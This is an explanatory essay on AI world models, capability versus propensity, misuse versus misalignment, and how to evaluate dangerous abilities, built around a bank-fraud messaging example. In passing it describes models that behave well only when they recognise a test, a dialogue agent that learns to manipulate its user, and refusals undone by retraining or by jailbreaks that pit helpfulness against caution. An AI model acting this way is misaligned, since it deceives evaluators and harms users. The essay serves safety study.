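# What an AI Model Knows and How It Can Be Used for Harm: Separating World Models from Manipulation and Misuse

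## What a world model is, and what harm requires besides it

In artificial intelligence, a world model is what a system has learned that lets it predict how the world will respond to events and actions. For a language model, that world includes people, including what they believe, what frightens them and how they respond to messages. It also includes chemistry, computer networks and other fields in which knowledge can be used to do damage. How well a system predicts such things is a separate question from whether anyone will use its predictions to cause harm, and researchers have developed different ways to measure each.

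A language model might predict well how a frightened customer reacts to a message from a bank. Given a text message saying that someone has just tried to withdraw £900, it predicts that the customer will within minutes ring whatever number the message contains, without checking it against the number on the back of their card. A bank's security team can use this prediction to write a fraud warning that contains no number and tells customers to ring the one on their card. A novelist can use the same prediction to make a chapter convincing, and a fraudster can use it to write a text message with his own number in it.

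### Two senses of the term

The idea is older than AI research. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds use small working models of reality to try out actions before taking them. The term has since spread so widely that it remains loosely defined, as Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. In their survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sort its uses by two functions: representing how the world is and works, and predicting its future states.

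The predictor sense is common in model-based reinforcement learning, where a system plans its actions using a learned model of its surroundings. The world model takes the current state and a possible action and predicts the state that would follow. Research on language agents, which are language models that operate software, has adopted this sense. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a "language world model" that reads the history of an interaction and the agent's latest action, then writes out what the environment will return, such as the output of a terminal command or the next state of a phone's screen. It is trained to match what the environment actually returned. In the bank case, the text message is the action, and the model has to predict the customer's response.

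Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, mostly uses the representation sense. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) ask whether a simple function can read a meaningful state of the world off a network's internal activity, and they deliberately leave out the effects of actions. One of their examples is a network that other researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or displeased, which Li and colleagues treat as a model of the reviewer's state of mind. The counterpart in the bank case would be a pattern of activity that stands for "this customer is frightened". Li and colleagues also require that the state not be just as easy to read off the input. If a count of alarmed words already separates frightened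 customers from calm ones, finding the same distinction inside the network reveals little about what the network has learned.

A system can be a world model in one sense but not the other. A lookup table could predict every next position in noughts and crosses without error, which would satisfy someone who judges a world model by its forecasts, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats the dispute as one about which sense should take priority. It favours understanding, because a video generator may produce realistic futures and still lose track of the hidden causes that matter for control. Both senses are useful for studying harm. A fraudster needs only the forecast, but anyone who wants to find dangerous knowledge inside a network, watch for its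 use or remove it needs to know how the network represents it.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a world model. The Shanghai team limits the term to models of the physical world, while Ding and colleagues also include simulations of social interaction and human decisions. A model of the bank's customer counts only under the broader definition.

### From a prediction to a harm

A system that forecasts what a customer will do also needs a policy to decide whether to write to her. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Zhu defines it as a mapping from the history so far and the current task to a probability for each available action. The policy therefore takes the task as an input, while a model of how the environment responds doesn't need it.

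Zhu also describes how a system can build a policy from a predictive model. It predicts the outcome of each candidate sequence of actions, compares the outcomes with a goal, takes the first step of the best sequence, observes what happens and plans again. In the bank example, the system would draft fifty wordings, predict the customer's response to each and send the one that scores best. If the goal is for her to ring the number on her card, this produces an effective warning. Changing only the scoring, so that the goal is for her to read a passcode to a stranger, produces an effective scam.

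Language models blur this separation. Suppose the training text contains conversations between swindlers and their victims. Training a model to predict the next word teaches it to predict both the victims' replies, which is world modelling, and the swindlers' messages, which is learning a policy. Zhu points out that the two need not be in separate networks. The distinction is between functions, so a developer may not be able to remove one and keep the other. Zhu also cautions that continuing a text plausibly does not guarantee accurate predictions about unfamiliar actions, so writing fluently about victims is weak evidence that a model can predict their behaviour.

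A policy still does not rob anyone. The table follows the same prediction through its three uses.

| | Fraud warning | Novel | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The customer keeps her money | The reader believes the scene | The customer gives up a passcode |
| Action chosen | Wording that sends her to the number on her card | Wording that rings true | Wording that keeps her from checking |
| Means of acting | The bank's messaging system | A manuscript | A bulk-messaging account and a plausible phone number |
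| Safeguards | None has to fail | None has to fail | The model's refusal, the spam filter and the bank's payment checks all have to fail |
| Person affected | A customer, protected | A reader, entertained | A customer, robbed |

A system's *affordances* are the means of acting it has been given, such as a tool, an account or internet access. A *safeguard* is anything that keeps a capability from being used for harm, such as trained refusal, filters or restricted access. If any one item in the fraud column is missing, the theft fails, which is why so much safety work consists of guarding a single item.

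Some of these barriers are weaker than they look, because a determined person can supply what the model lacks. If the model has no access to a phone network, a fraudster can make the calls himself. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) note in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that the user, hired workers or other AI systems can also supply missing skills. Safeguards inside the model are vulnerable too. Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that current training gives language models only shallow dispositions to behave well, and that attackers get round these by setting one norm against another. For example, a fraudster might say that he trains bank staff to recognise scams, so that the norm of being helpful conflicts with the norm of being cautious.

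### Capability, propensity and uplift

A *capability* is something a system would reliably succeed at if directed to do it. The bank model is capable of fraud if, when instructed, it writes texts that get customers to hand over passcodes. A single refusal or clumsy draft doesn't show whether it can do this. Evaluators therefore use *elicitation*, which means trying to bring out the model's best performance, for example by rewording the request or training the model further on the task.

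*Propensity* is how often a system does something when it could also do otherwise. An example is how often a model uses false alarms when asked to raise the response rate of a bank's messages by any method. CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, and warns that measurements easily confuse the two. A model that gives more true answers than its predecessor may have become more honest, or it may just have learned more facts. Likewise, a model that writes fewer convincing fraud texts may have become more restrained or less skilled.

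Capability also differs from *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the means they already had. A model that writes scam texts as well as a practised fraudster may give him almost nothing, because he already has scripts that work, while a beginner who has never written one gains a great deal. Because uplift depends on the person as well as the model, no test of the model alone can measure it.

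*Persuasion* is any attempt to change what a person believes or does, such as the bank's warning. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. The fraudster's text is manipulation because its urgency is meant to stop the customer from checking. *Misuse* is harm that a person causes on purpose with a model's help. Because manipulation is about method and misuse is about purpose, either can occur without the other. A bank that invents a crisis to scare its customers into changing weak passwords manipulates them for their own good. A burglar who asks a model which locks are easiest to force misuses it without persuading anyone.

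### Whose intent

*Intent* is the purpose for which an action is chosen, and in the bank case the user, the developer or the model could have it. The user may want the customer's money. The developer may have built the system for a harmful purpose, as a lender would if it trained a chatbot to frighten people into buying insurance. The model may pursue a purpose that nobody gave it. Shevlane and colleagues, for example, raise the possibility that a dialogue agent has learned the goal of manipulating its user. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can have intent in a full sense, but its propensities can be measured either way.

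Misuse requires harmful intent only from the user. The customer can lose her savings even if the developer is scrupulous and the model has no goals of its own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore treats misuse as a separate area of risk from misalignment, in which the system's own behaviour departs from what people intend.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) go further and argue that, for future general-purpose AI agents, reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. They argue that an agent aligned in the sense of doing what people want can also do what malicious people want, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think this conflict is avoidable in principle, because there are ways to align a system without making misuse easier.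 Much depends on whose wishes an aligned model is supposed to follow, since a model that refuses to help a fraudster disobeys its user but does what nearly everyone else wants.

### How the distinction entered AI evaluation

The split between capability and intent became an organising idea of AI safety testing in May 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes proposed two kinds of test for extreme risks. They defined these as risks of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the political order. Dangerous-capability evaluations would measure how far a model could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations would test whether it was inclined to do so.

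Their list of dangerous capabilities treated a world model's predictions as one component of deception. The deception entry included accurately predicting the effect of a lie on a human, as in the bank case, along with constructing believable falsehoods and keeping track of what to withhold. Persuasion and manipulation shared a single entry, defined by success in shaping beliefs and getting people to act, without distinguishing honest from dishonest means. An early test of such skills at Google DeepMind was a game called "Make-me-say", in which a language model had to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word.

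As a rule of thumb, the group proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. This rule sets intent aside when rating the danger, but intent matters again when deciding on release, because the developer would need strong controls against misuse and strong assurance that the model behaves as intended. The group expected this assurance to be harder to get than the capability results. Good behaviour has to hold in settings that no tester can foresee, and a model that can recognise a test could behave well only while it is being tested.

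The scheme did not neatly separate the model's intent from the user's. Among the behaviours that alignment evaluations should look for, the group listed resistance to malicious users who try to reach dangerous capabilities. Testing for that resistance measures a safeguard against the user's intent, whatever the model's own goals may be. Later usage has tended to replace "alignment" with the more neutral "propensity". For example, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by scientists from 11 countries, has a section on assessing dangerous capabilities and propensities. The division also appears in regulation. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary of the code by the law firm BCLP, reports that the code names capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and propensities, such as lawlessness, as sources of systemic risk.

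### Neutral knowledge and hazardous knowledge

One view is that knowledge is neutral until someone uses it, and that the harm lies in the goal and the use, so protection should concentrate there. The bank case supports this view. The warning requires the same understanding of fear as the fraud, so a developer who removed that understanding would take it from the bank as well as the thief.

The opposing view is that some knowledge is so close to harm that holding it is already a risk. This view usually starts from the concept of an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) introduced in *Information Hazards* to describe the risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that can cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished several forms. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. The idea of using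 nuclear fission for a bomb was an idea hazard even without details, because a reader with the right background could work them out. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent possibility in material that is already public, so that an adversary no longer has to search for it.

The last of these closely fits language models. Millière, who applies Bostrom's concept to them, points to information that is public but hard to find, and to a model's ability to retrieve it, explain it and tailor it to a user's circumstances. The defence that information is already on the internet is much weaker for a system whose main strength is finding and explaining it.

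Still, Bostrom's definition concerns dissemination. Under it, knowledge is hazardous only to the extent that it might get out, so calling a model's knowledge a risk requires the further premise that users can persuade the model to reveal it or thieves can copy the model. Bostrom also catalogued harms but expressly did not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so his typology cannot by itself justify keeping anything from a model. He remarked that better prediction of social unrest could be used for good or ill, which is close to what the neutral view holds about the frightened customer.

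Each of the two views may be right about a different kind of knowledge. Understanding what a customer fears has many honest uses, and a fraudster who understands it still needs phone numbers, a way to receive the money and a new victim for each theft. Far fewer people have an honest use for a method of making a pathogen more lethal, and one successful use could kill a great many people, though it would also require a laboratory and the skill to carry out the method.

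If knowledge is neutral until used, two models with the same knowledge should do very different amounts of harm depending on their policies, users and safeguards. But if some knowledge is hazardous to hold, harm should depend on what a model has learned even where the safeguards are good, because anyone who gets past them once gets all the knowledge behind them.

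## Mathematical results linking prediction, goals and behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes precise the claim that two systems with the same knowledge can behave very differently. Any two of a world model, a goal and a policy constrain the third. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model, usually on the assumption that the agent following the policy chooses well. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supplied the third case, deriving the world model from a policy and its goals.

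### One table and several goals

Suppose a fraudster posing as a bank's security team has phoned a customer and told her to move her savings to a "safe account". A messaging system can now send her an alarming text, send her a plain text explaining this kind of fraud, or send nothing. The invented table below is the system's entire world model.

| Action | She transfers the money | She rings the bank | She does neither |
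|---|---|---|---|
| Frighten | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Inform | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Silence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Nothing in the table favours one row over another. A system whose goal is a transfer plans by picking the row with the largest entry in the first column, so it frightens her. A system whose goal is a call to the bank does the same with the next column, so it informs her. The two systems agree on every forecast, but compared with silence, the first triples her risk of losing the money and the second cuts it to a fifth.

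An observer who has the table and sees the system inform her cannot tell which goal led to the choice. The system may be maximising calls, or it may be minimising transfers, since 0.02 is the lowest entry in the transfers column. It may also belong to a dishonest contractor who takes £100 from each transfer and earns £60 from the bank for each call his texts bring in. He can expect £38 from informing her, £36 from frightening her and £19 from silence, so he informs her too.

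Watching the system in other circumstances helps reveal its goal, as long as the observer can assume that it chooses well. Suppose a new version of the fraud makes the plain text backfire, so that 20% of the customers who receive it transfer their money while 60% still ring. A system that maximises calls would keep sending the text, while one that minimises transfers would send nothing. The contractor would also keep sending it, so revealing his goal requires a different change. If frightening customers led to transfers 40% of the time in the original table, doing so would earn him £46, and he would switch to frightening them.

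### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Researchers have long disputed whether a capable agent needs a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. People on the other side often cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues find the theorem much weaker than its reputation, because it shows only that such a regulator follows a deterministic policy, and even a policy that takes the same action in every state is deterministic.

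Their own Theorem 1 assumes that the agent is competent at many goals. It also assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals (such as reaching one state, taking a certain action there and then reaching another state) or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

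The agent also has a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, for example, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves half the time.

Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in one state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that, for *n* greater than 1, the agent's policy alone determines an estimate *P̂* whose error satisfies

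|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *P* = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11 at goal depth 51 and 0.06 at depth 201. Even an agent with a high failure rate must therefore have learned accurate probabilities if that rate does not rise on deep enough goals.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. In the bank example, the system sends the plain text to ten customers in turn, each equally likely to ring. Its first action commits it to the goal that at most *k* of them will ring or the goal that more than *k* will. The tester repeats the offer with *k* rising from zero and looks only at that first action. If the true chance of a call is 0.60, more than five customers ring with probability 0.63, so at *k* = 5 the best choice is "more than *k*". At *k* = 6 the best choice becomes "at most *k*", because six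 or fewer ring with probability 0.62. The tester can infer from this switch that about six in ten customers ring.

The switch point gives a less precise estimate when the agent is less competent. With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent may choose the less likely goal whenever that goal is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch at five, six or seven, and the tester's estimate could fall between 0.5 and 0.7. More trials narrow the range. A goal with *m* trials has depth 2*m* + 1, so depths 51 and 201 correspond to 25 and 100 trials.

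The guarantee is weak for rare events. Informing the customer leads to a transfer with probability 0.02, but the bound for that entry at depth 51 is about 0.03, which is larger than the probability. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 could treat such transfers as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. A system can therefore handle a bank's messages competently without having learned that one in fifty informed customers still loses her savings.

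Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so its error bound guaranteed nothing. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the mean error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200. These agents planned with explicit world models that the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an agent's world model can be recovered from its behaviour, but the claim that every general agent must acquire such a model rests on the proof.

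The theorem implies that any agent able to reliably carry out long and varied plans involving people must contain good predictions of how people respond, even if its developers never set out to build a world model. Failure at such plans is much weaker evidence of ignorance. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned a world model but plan badly, in which case their procedure underestimates its knowledge. An agent that refused every goal involving transfers would look just as ignorant, although its table might be perfect. The theorem proves only that the information is in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning.

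### Agents outside the theorem

Agents that look only one step ahead, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action, need far less. In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of even the best such agent reveals nothing about the size of any probability. If every action led to a call with the same chance, any choice would be optimal, whether that chance were 0.01 or 0.99. In the bank example, an agent that picks the plain text to get a call shows that this text ranks highest, but it would also rank highest if the three chances were 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01. A fraudster can therefore do real damage by sending out several wordings and keeping whichever draws the most replies, with no model of his victims beyond that ranking.

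Theorem 1's assumptions fit people poorly, because nobody can fully observe a customer's state of mind. They also don't fit the many AI systems that choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both cases. The extension requires a failure rate below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two either-or goals always achieves at least half the best chance of success without revealing anything about its world model. The guarantee is also looser. For *P* = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.2, the error is at most about 0.21 at depth 51, roughly twice the original bound, and 0.09 at depth 201, roughly one and a half times the original.

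Cifuentes's extension to partial observation is less helpful for human cases than it first appears. The goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. In the bank example, the goal would be that the customer is frightened, whether or not anything she types shows it. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result, because in his proof the agent can wander at random until it reaches the state it needs.

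However, he shows that the agent can be less general than the original theorem required. It only needs to choose between two sequences of sub-goals, whereas the original proof uses goals that combine a very large number of sequences. For a deterministic agent with a failure rate below 0.5, the error then shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than the original bound.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent meets the original condition. They prove that if a deterministic agent is suboptimal and chooses its actions from the current state alone, then for any failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The proof does not cover agents that remember their history, but it is plausible that they too are better at some goals than others, and that a worst-case guarantee over all goals reflects their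 worst performance.

Their alternative certifies one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success depends only on that transition. A system might pass for "informing leads to a call" and fail for "frightening leads to a transfer". Separate results like these would be more useful to a safety evaluator than a single grade for the whole table. One drawback is that part of the permitted error depends on the failure rate and does not shrink with depth. This part is about 0.08 when *P* = 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.2. Another is that the procedure takes the true probability as an input, so the evaluator has to know how often frightened customers transfer money before checking whether the system knows it.

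Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt on agents that adapt to changed environments, and conclude that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to a new goal. For example, if frightened customers are always in a hurry, an agent can pursue every goal optimally without knowing whether the fear causes the hurry. It would need to know this if a bank introduced a compulsory delay that removed the hurry but not the fear.

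### From a world model to an action

Theorem 1 shows that a sufficiently general agent contains a world model. The converse does not hold, because a world model alone does not select actions. The bank table produces an action only when someone adds a goal and a rule for selecting the action that serves it.

In the toy case, this addition is only the name of a column and the instruction to take the largest entry. It requires no further data about customers. Richens and colleagues make the general point that an accurate world model can yield good policies for *any* well-defined objective without more experience of the environment. They also observe that their proof requires an agent to master only a small set of simple goals. Training on a few harmless tasks could therefore, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge for every other task, including harmful ones.

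A user's question can supply the goal that a predictive system lacks. Zhu describes a joint probability distribution over actions and outcomes, which can yield a policy, a forecast of what an action will lead to, or an inference about which action led to an observed change. Suppose past records contain the three actions of the bank table in equal numbers, and a user asks a system that only predicts which message most probably came before a transfer. The answer is the alarming text, with probability 0.71, because it accounts for 0.30 of the column's total of 0.42. The system has only made a prediction, but the user set the goal by asking about transfers, and he sends the message himself. This complicates proposals to make AI safe by building systems that only predict.

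Selection becomes harder as the number of options grows. A series of ten texts, each of one of three kinds, has 59,049 possible sequences, and a system that composes its own wording cannot list all its options. Forecasting errors also accumulate. If each forecast is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of twenty is entirely right only 36% of the time. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise across real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and "possibly much harder". A system that can predict how customers react may be close to producing one effective scam text but still far from sustaining a fraud for months against the bank's countermeasures.

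### Why behaviour does not reveal a goal

The crooked contractor always chose what was best for him, yet he could still hide among honest systems. Inferring an agent's goals is far harder when the observer can't assume that the agent chooses what is best for itself. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and a planner, which turns those scores into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They assume the observer already has complete knowledge of the environment and the policy, so further observation would add nothing.

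Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is.

A system that informs the bank's customer might be a competent protector, which aims for few transfers and picks the action that produces the fewest. It might also be an incompetent fraudster, which aims for many transfers but reliably picks the action that produces the fewest. Changing the numbers in the table exposed the contractor, but it cannot distinguish these two systems, because both always choose the action with the lowest entry in the transfer column.

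Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the hopeless fraudster, silly as that hypothesis is. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to that length, so the fraudster is about as simple as the protector. Emptier explanations are simpler than either, such as one in which every action is worth nothing and the planner just follows the policy. This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its central propositions semi-formal.

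Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what the agent values or how it reasons that observation alone cannot supply. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and they often agree. The paper is about humans, but its theorem holds regardless of who or what follows the policy. Investigators studying an AI system still have to make an assumption about its planner, but they have better grounds for one because they may know the training objective and can examine the network's internals.

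Evaluators who only measure propensity, by counting how often a system sends the alarming text, avoid much of the difficulty. They need a theory of the system's goal to predict its behaviour in circumstances unlike the ones they counted, especially if it gets better at planning. As planning improves, a system that aims to protect customers keeps informing them, but one that aims to defraud them and currently plans badly starts to frighten them.

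The same framework yields a definition of manipulation. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, an agent may be manipulating or overriding a person's preferences when it pushes them towards situations in which their policy serves their own reward function very badly. The alarming text fits this definition because it panics the customer into acting against her own interest. This comes close to defining manipulation by its effect on reasoning, but applying it requires first deciding what the customer really wants, which cannot be inferred from her behaviour without normative assumptions.

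### Models built for one purpose

So far the table has come first and the goal afterwards. Developers sometimes build them together, and then the world model itself bears the mark of the goal. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a system with limited capacity should model only what its planning will use. Their definition relies on the Bellman update, a standard step in planning that computes what a state is worth under a policy π from the value *v* of the states that may follow:

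(T_π *v*)(*s*) = E[ *r*(*s*, *A*) + γ *v*(*S*′) ].

Here *r* is the immediate reward for taking action *A* in state *s*, *S*′ is the next state, γ is a discount on the future, and E is the average over the policy's actions and their outcomes. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every policy and value function in those sets.

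In the bank example, suppose a transfer is worth 1 and the other outcomes are worth 0. Every model with the correct first column is then value equivalent to the true table, even one that swaps the other two columns. A fraudster could plan equally well with the swapped table. A bank that wanted calls and relied on that table would conclude that silence produces them 75% of the time, and it would stop warning anybody. If the developer adds a second value function that rewards calls, the swapped table no longer qualifies. Two entries in each row must now be correct, and because each row sums to 1, the third must be too, so only the true table remains. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model of the environment remains.

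*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the practical appeal of a model that can ignore whatever is unrelated to its task. For safety, this means that useful models with dangerous gaps in their knowledge are possible in principle. A system that only ever compares informing someone with staying silent doesn't need to predict the effects of frightening them correctly. Grimm and colleagues think this principle underlies several successful systems, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games without being told the rules. Language models differ because their initial training rewards predicting text of every kind. This resembles the conventional approach that Grimm and colleagues contrast with their own, in which a model learns to predict observed outcomes regardless of how it will later be used. Such training teaches a model to predict many things that no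 particular purpose required.

Tailoring a model to its purpose also fails to prevent misuse where that protection would be most welcome, in models built to prevent harm. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model which is value equivalent for a set of value functions is also value equivalent for all their linear combinations, which include each function multiplied by −1. A table good enough for minimising transfers is therefore good enough for maximising them, provided that both planners compare the same actions. A developer can leave out what a fraudster needs from a model that forecasts how many customers will ring the bank, but not from one built to prevent fraud.

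## Philosophical arguments about ability, intent and pure prediction

The bank's messaging system had a world model small enough to print as a table, so anyone could see what the system could achieve. Nobody has such a table for a language model, so evaluators have to infer its abilities from its behavior. The two can differ widely, for example when a model refuses a request it could carry out.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin define ability in a way that covers such cases. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". They reach this definition by setting out three requirements that any account of ability should meet.

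### What it takes to have an ability

Harding and Sharadin's running example is an imaginary man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may just be lucky, so the first requirement for having an ability is reliability. They make the same point with an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks every fragment of its output at random. This program has some tiny chance of producing any text that a good language model writes, yet it has almost no abilities. The degree of reliability required depends on the ability. For a harmful one, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern.

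The second requirement is to separate competence from performance. In a badly lit room, Kevin will misjudge vases that he would judge correctly in daylight, but he still has the same ability. A language model's results likewise vary with the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing words from the model's probabilities, and how the software splits text into fragments. Harding and Sharadin treat these as background conditions. They define the model as only the mathematical function that takes in text and scores every possible next fragment.

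An evaluator who accepts both requirements might say that a model can do something if it reliably does it under at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most evaluators use this definition, and they find it too generous because success can be a coincidence. Kevin may have memorised which vases are genuine, or he may be sorting them by wear, which happens to match authenticity in this collection. If someone tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

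Coincidences of this kind have misled real evaluations. Harding and Sharadin describe 2019 work on BERT, an early Google language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance fell on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

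Ruling out coincidental success matters most when an evaluator wants to predict how a model will do on new cases. It matters less for some harms, since a recipe for poison works equally well whether the model derived it or memorised it. Harding and Sharadin can accommodate this because they allow for abilities tied to a particular setting. For example, Kevin could do the job for an auctioneer who sells only vases Kevin has seen before.

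### What "trying" means for a model

Harding and Sharadin add a condition to the usual definition to exclude coincidences. They say a model can do X if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at X. They use "trying" as shorthand for being directed at X in this way, and take no position on whether models are agents.

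They also propose a behavioural test. An output is directed at a task if it changes when a detail that matters to the task changes, and stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when the question is reworded to ask for "the sum". The model that was told to output 57 fails the test because it still outputs 57 when the numbers change. A wrong output can still pass the test, so a model can attempt a task without succeeding at it.

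The test works less well for a scam text. The text should change if the evaluator changes the bank's name, but it will probably also change a little if he only rephrases his request. Harding and Sharadin concede that for some tasks, such as translation, every change to the input may be relevant. They also accept that behaviour alone never shows which explanation is best, so an evaluator may have to look inside the model.

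Trying, in their sense, requires much less than intent. When a model writes a scam text on request, its output is directed at producing words that get customers to ring a number. This doesn't show that the model wants the customers' savings, which would have to be tested separately.

### A model that refuses

On this account a refusal is not a failed attempt, because the output "I can't help with that" isn't directed at writing a scam text. Harding and Sharadin propose that evaluators discard such outputs and count successes among the rest. Suppose an evaluator requests a scam text 200 times. The model refuses 190 times and writes ten texts, nine of which work on volunteers. The success rate is 90% among attempts but only 4.5% among all requests, which makes the model look incompetent. The model's propensity, the 5% of requests on which it tried, is also worth reporting. Ten attempts are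 weak evidence, though, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. If a cautious model and a permissive one receive the same prompt, the gap between their scores may reflect only how often each one tried. Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best, even if that means using different prompts.

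They think the usual method of teaching models to refuse leaves most abilities intact. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward a model for outputs that people prefer. This training is brief compared with the training before it, and common versions penalise the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. A little further training can undo the refusals, and clever prompts can get round them. This suggests that the model complies less often but succeeds as often as before when it does comply.

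Filters leave the model unchanged. If a filter catches every harmful output, the deployed system can't produce any, but the model behind the filter still can. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap. A person can't break the vase while it is wrapped, but she is still able to break vases.

A harder case is a model whose refusal training worked so well that no prompt ever gets it to try. Most people would say that it had lost the ability, yet it might still succeed if it tried. Philosophers have long raised the same difficulty about people who would succeed at something if they tried but can't bring themselves to try. Harding and Sharadin suggest amending the definition to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. They measure availability by the probability that the model assigns to outputs that would count as the action. A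 model that always refuses assigns them almost no probability, so it lacks the ability under the amended definition.

Someone who steals a model can train it further, so saying that the original lacks the ability would do little to reassure its developer. Harding and Sharadin count the retrained model as a new one, so strictly speaking the original never acquires the ability. But they accept that success after light retraining is indirect evidence that the original could already do the task, and they suggest that the computing power needed for the retraining could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. The developer needs to know how much computing power that is, whether or not the original counts as having the ability.

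### What a user can do with the model

Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model can create malware" from "inexperienced programmers can create malware using the model", and point out that the second may be true when the first is false. They leave the relation between the two for other work, but the bank case shows how either can be true without the other.

Users may lack an ability that their model has, because the model refuses to help or its answers assume skills and equipment they don't have. Users may also achieve things with a model that it can't do reliably. Suppose only one in ten of a model's scam texts works. The model fails the reliability requirement, but a fraudster can make up for that by testing its drafts. If he sends out 20 different ones, and each succeeds or fails independently, he has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works.

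An unreliable model is more useful when its output is easy to test. Sending another text or running another version of a program takes almost no time or money. Someone trying to culture a pathogen may lose weeks to each failure and risk infecting himself, so an unreliable model helps him much less. A capability evaluation that requires high reliability could therefore understate what users can do with a model when its output is easy to test.

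### Whether intelligence constrains goals

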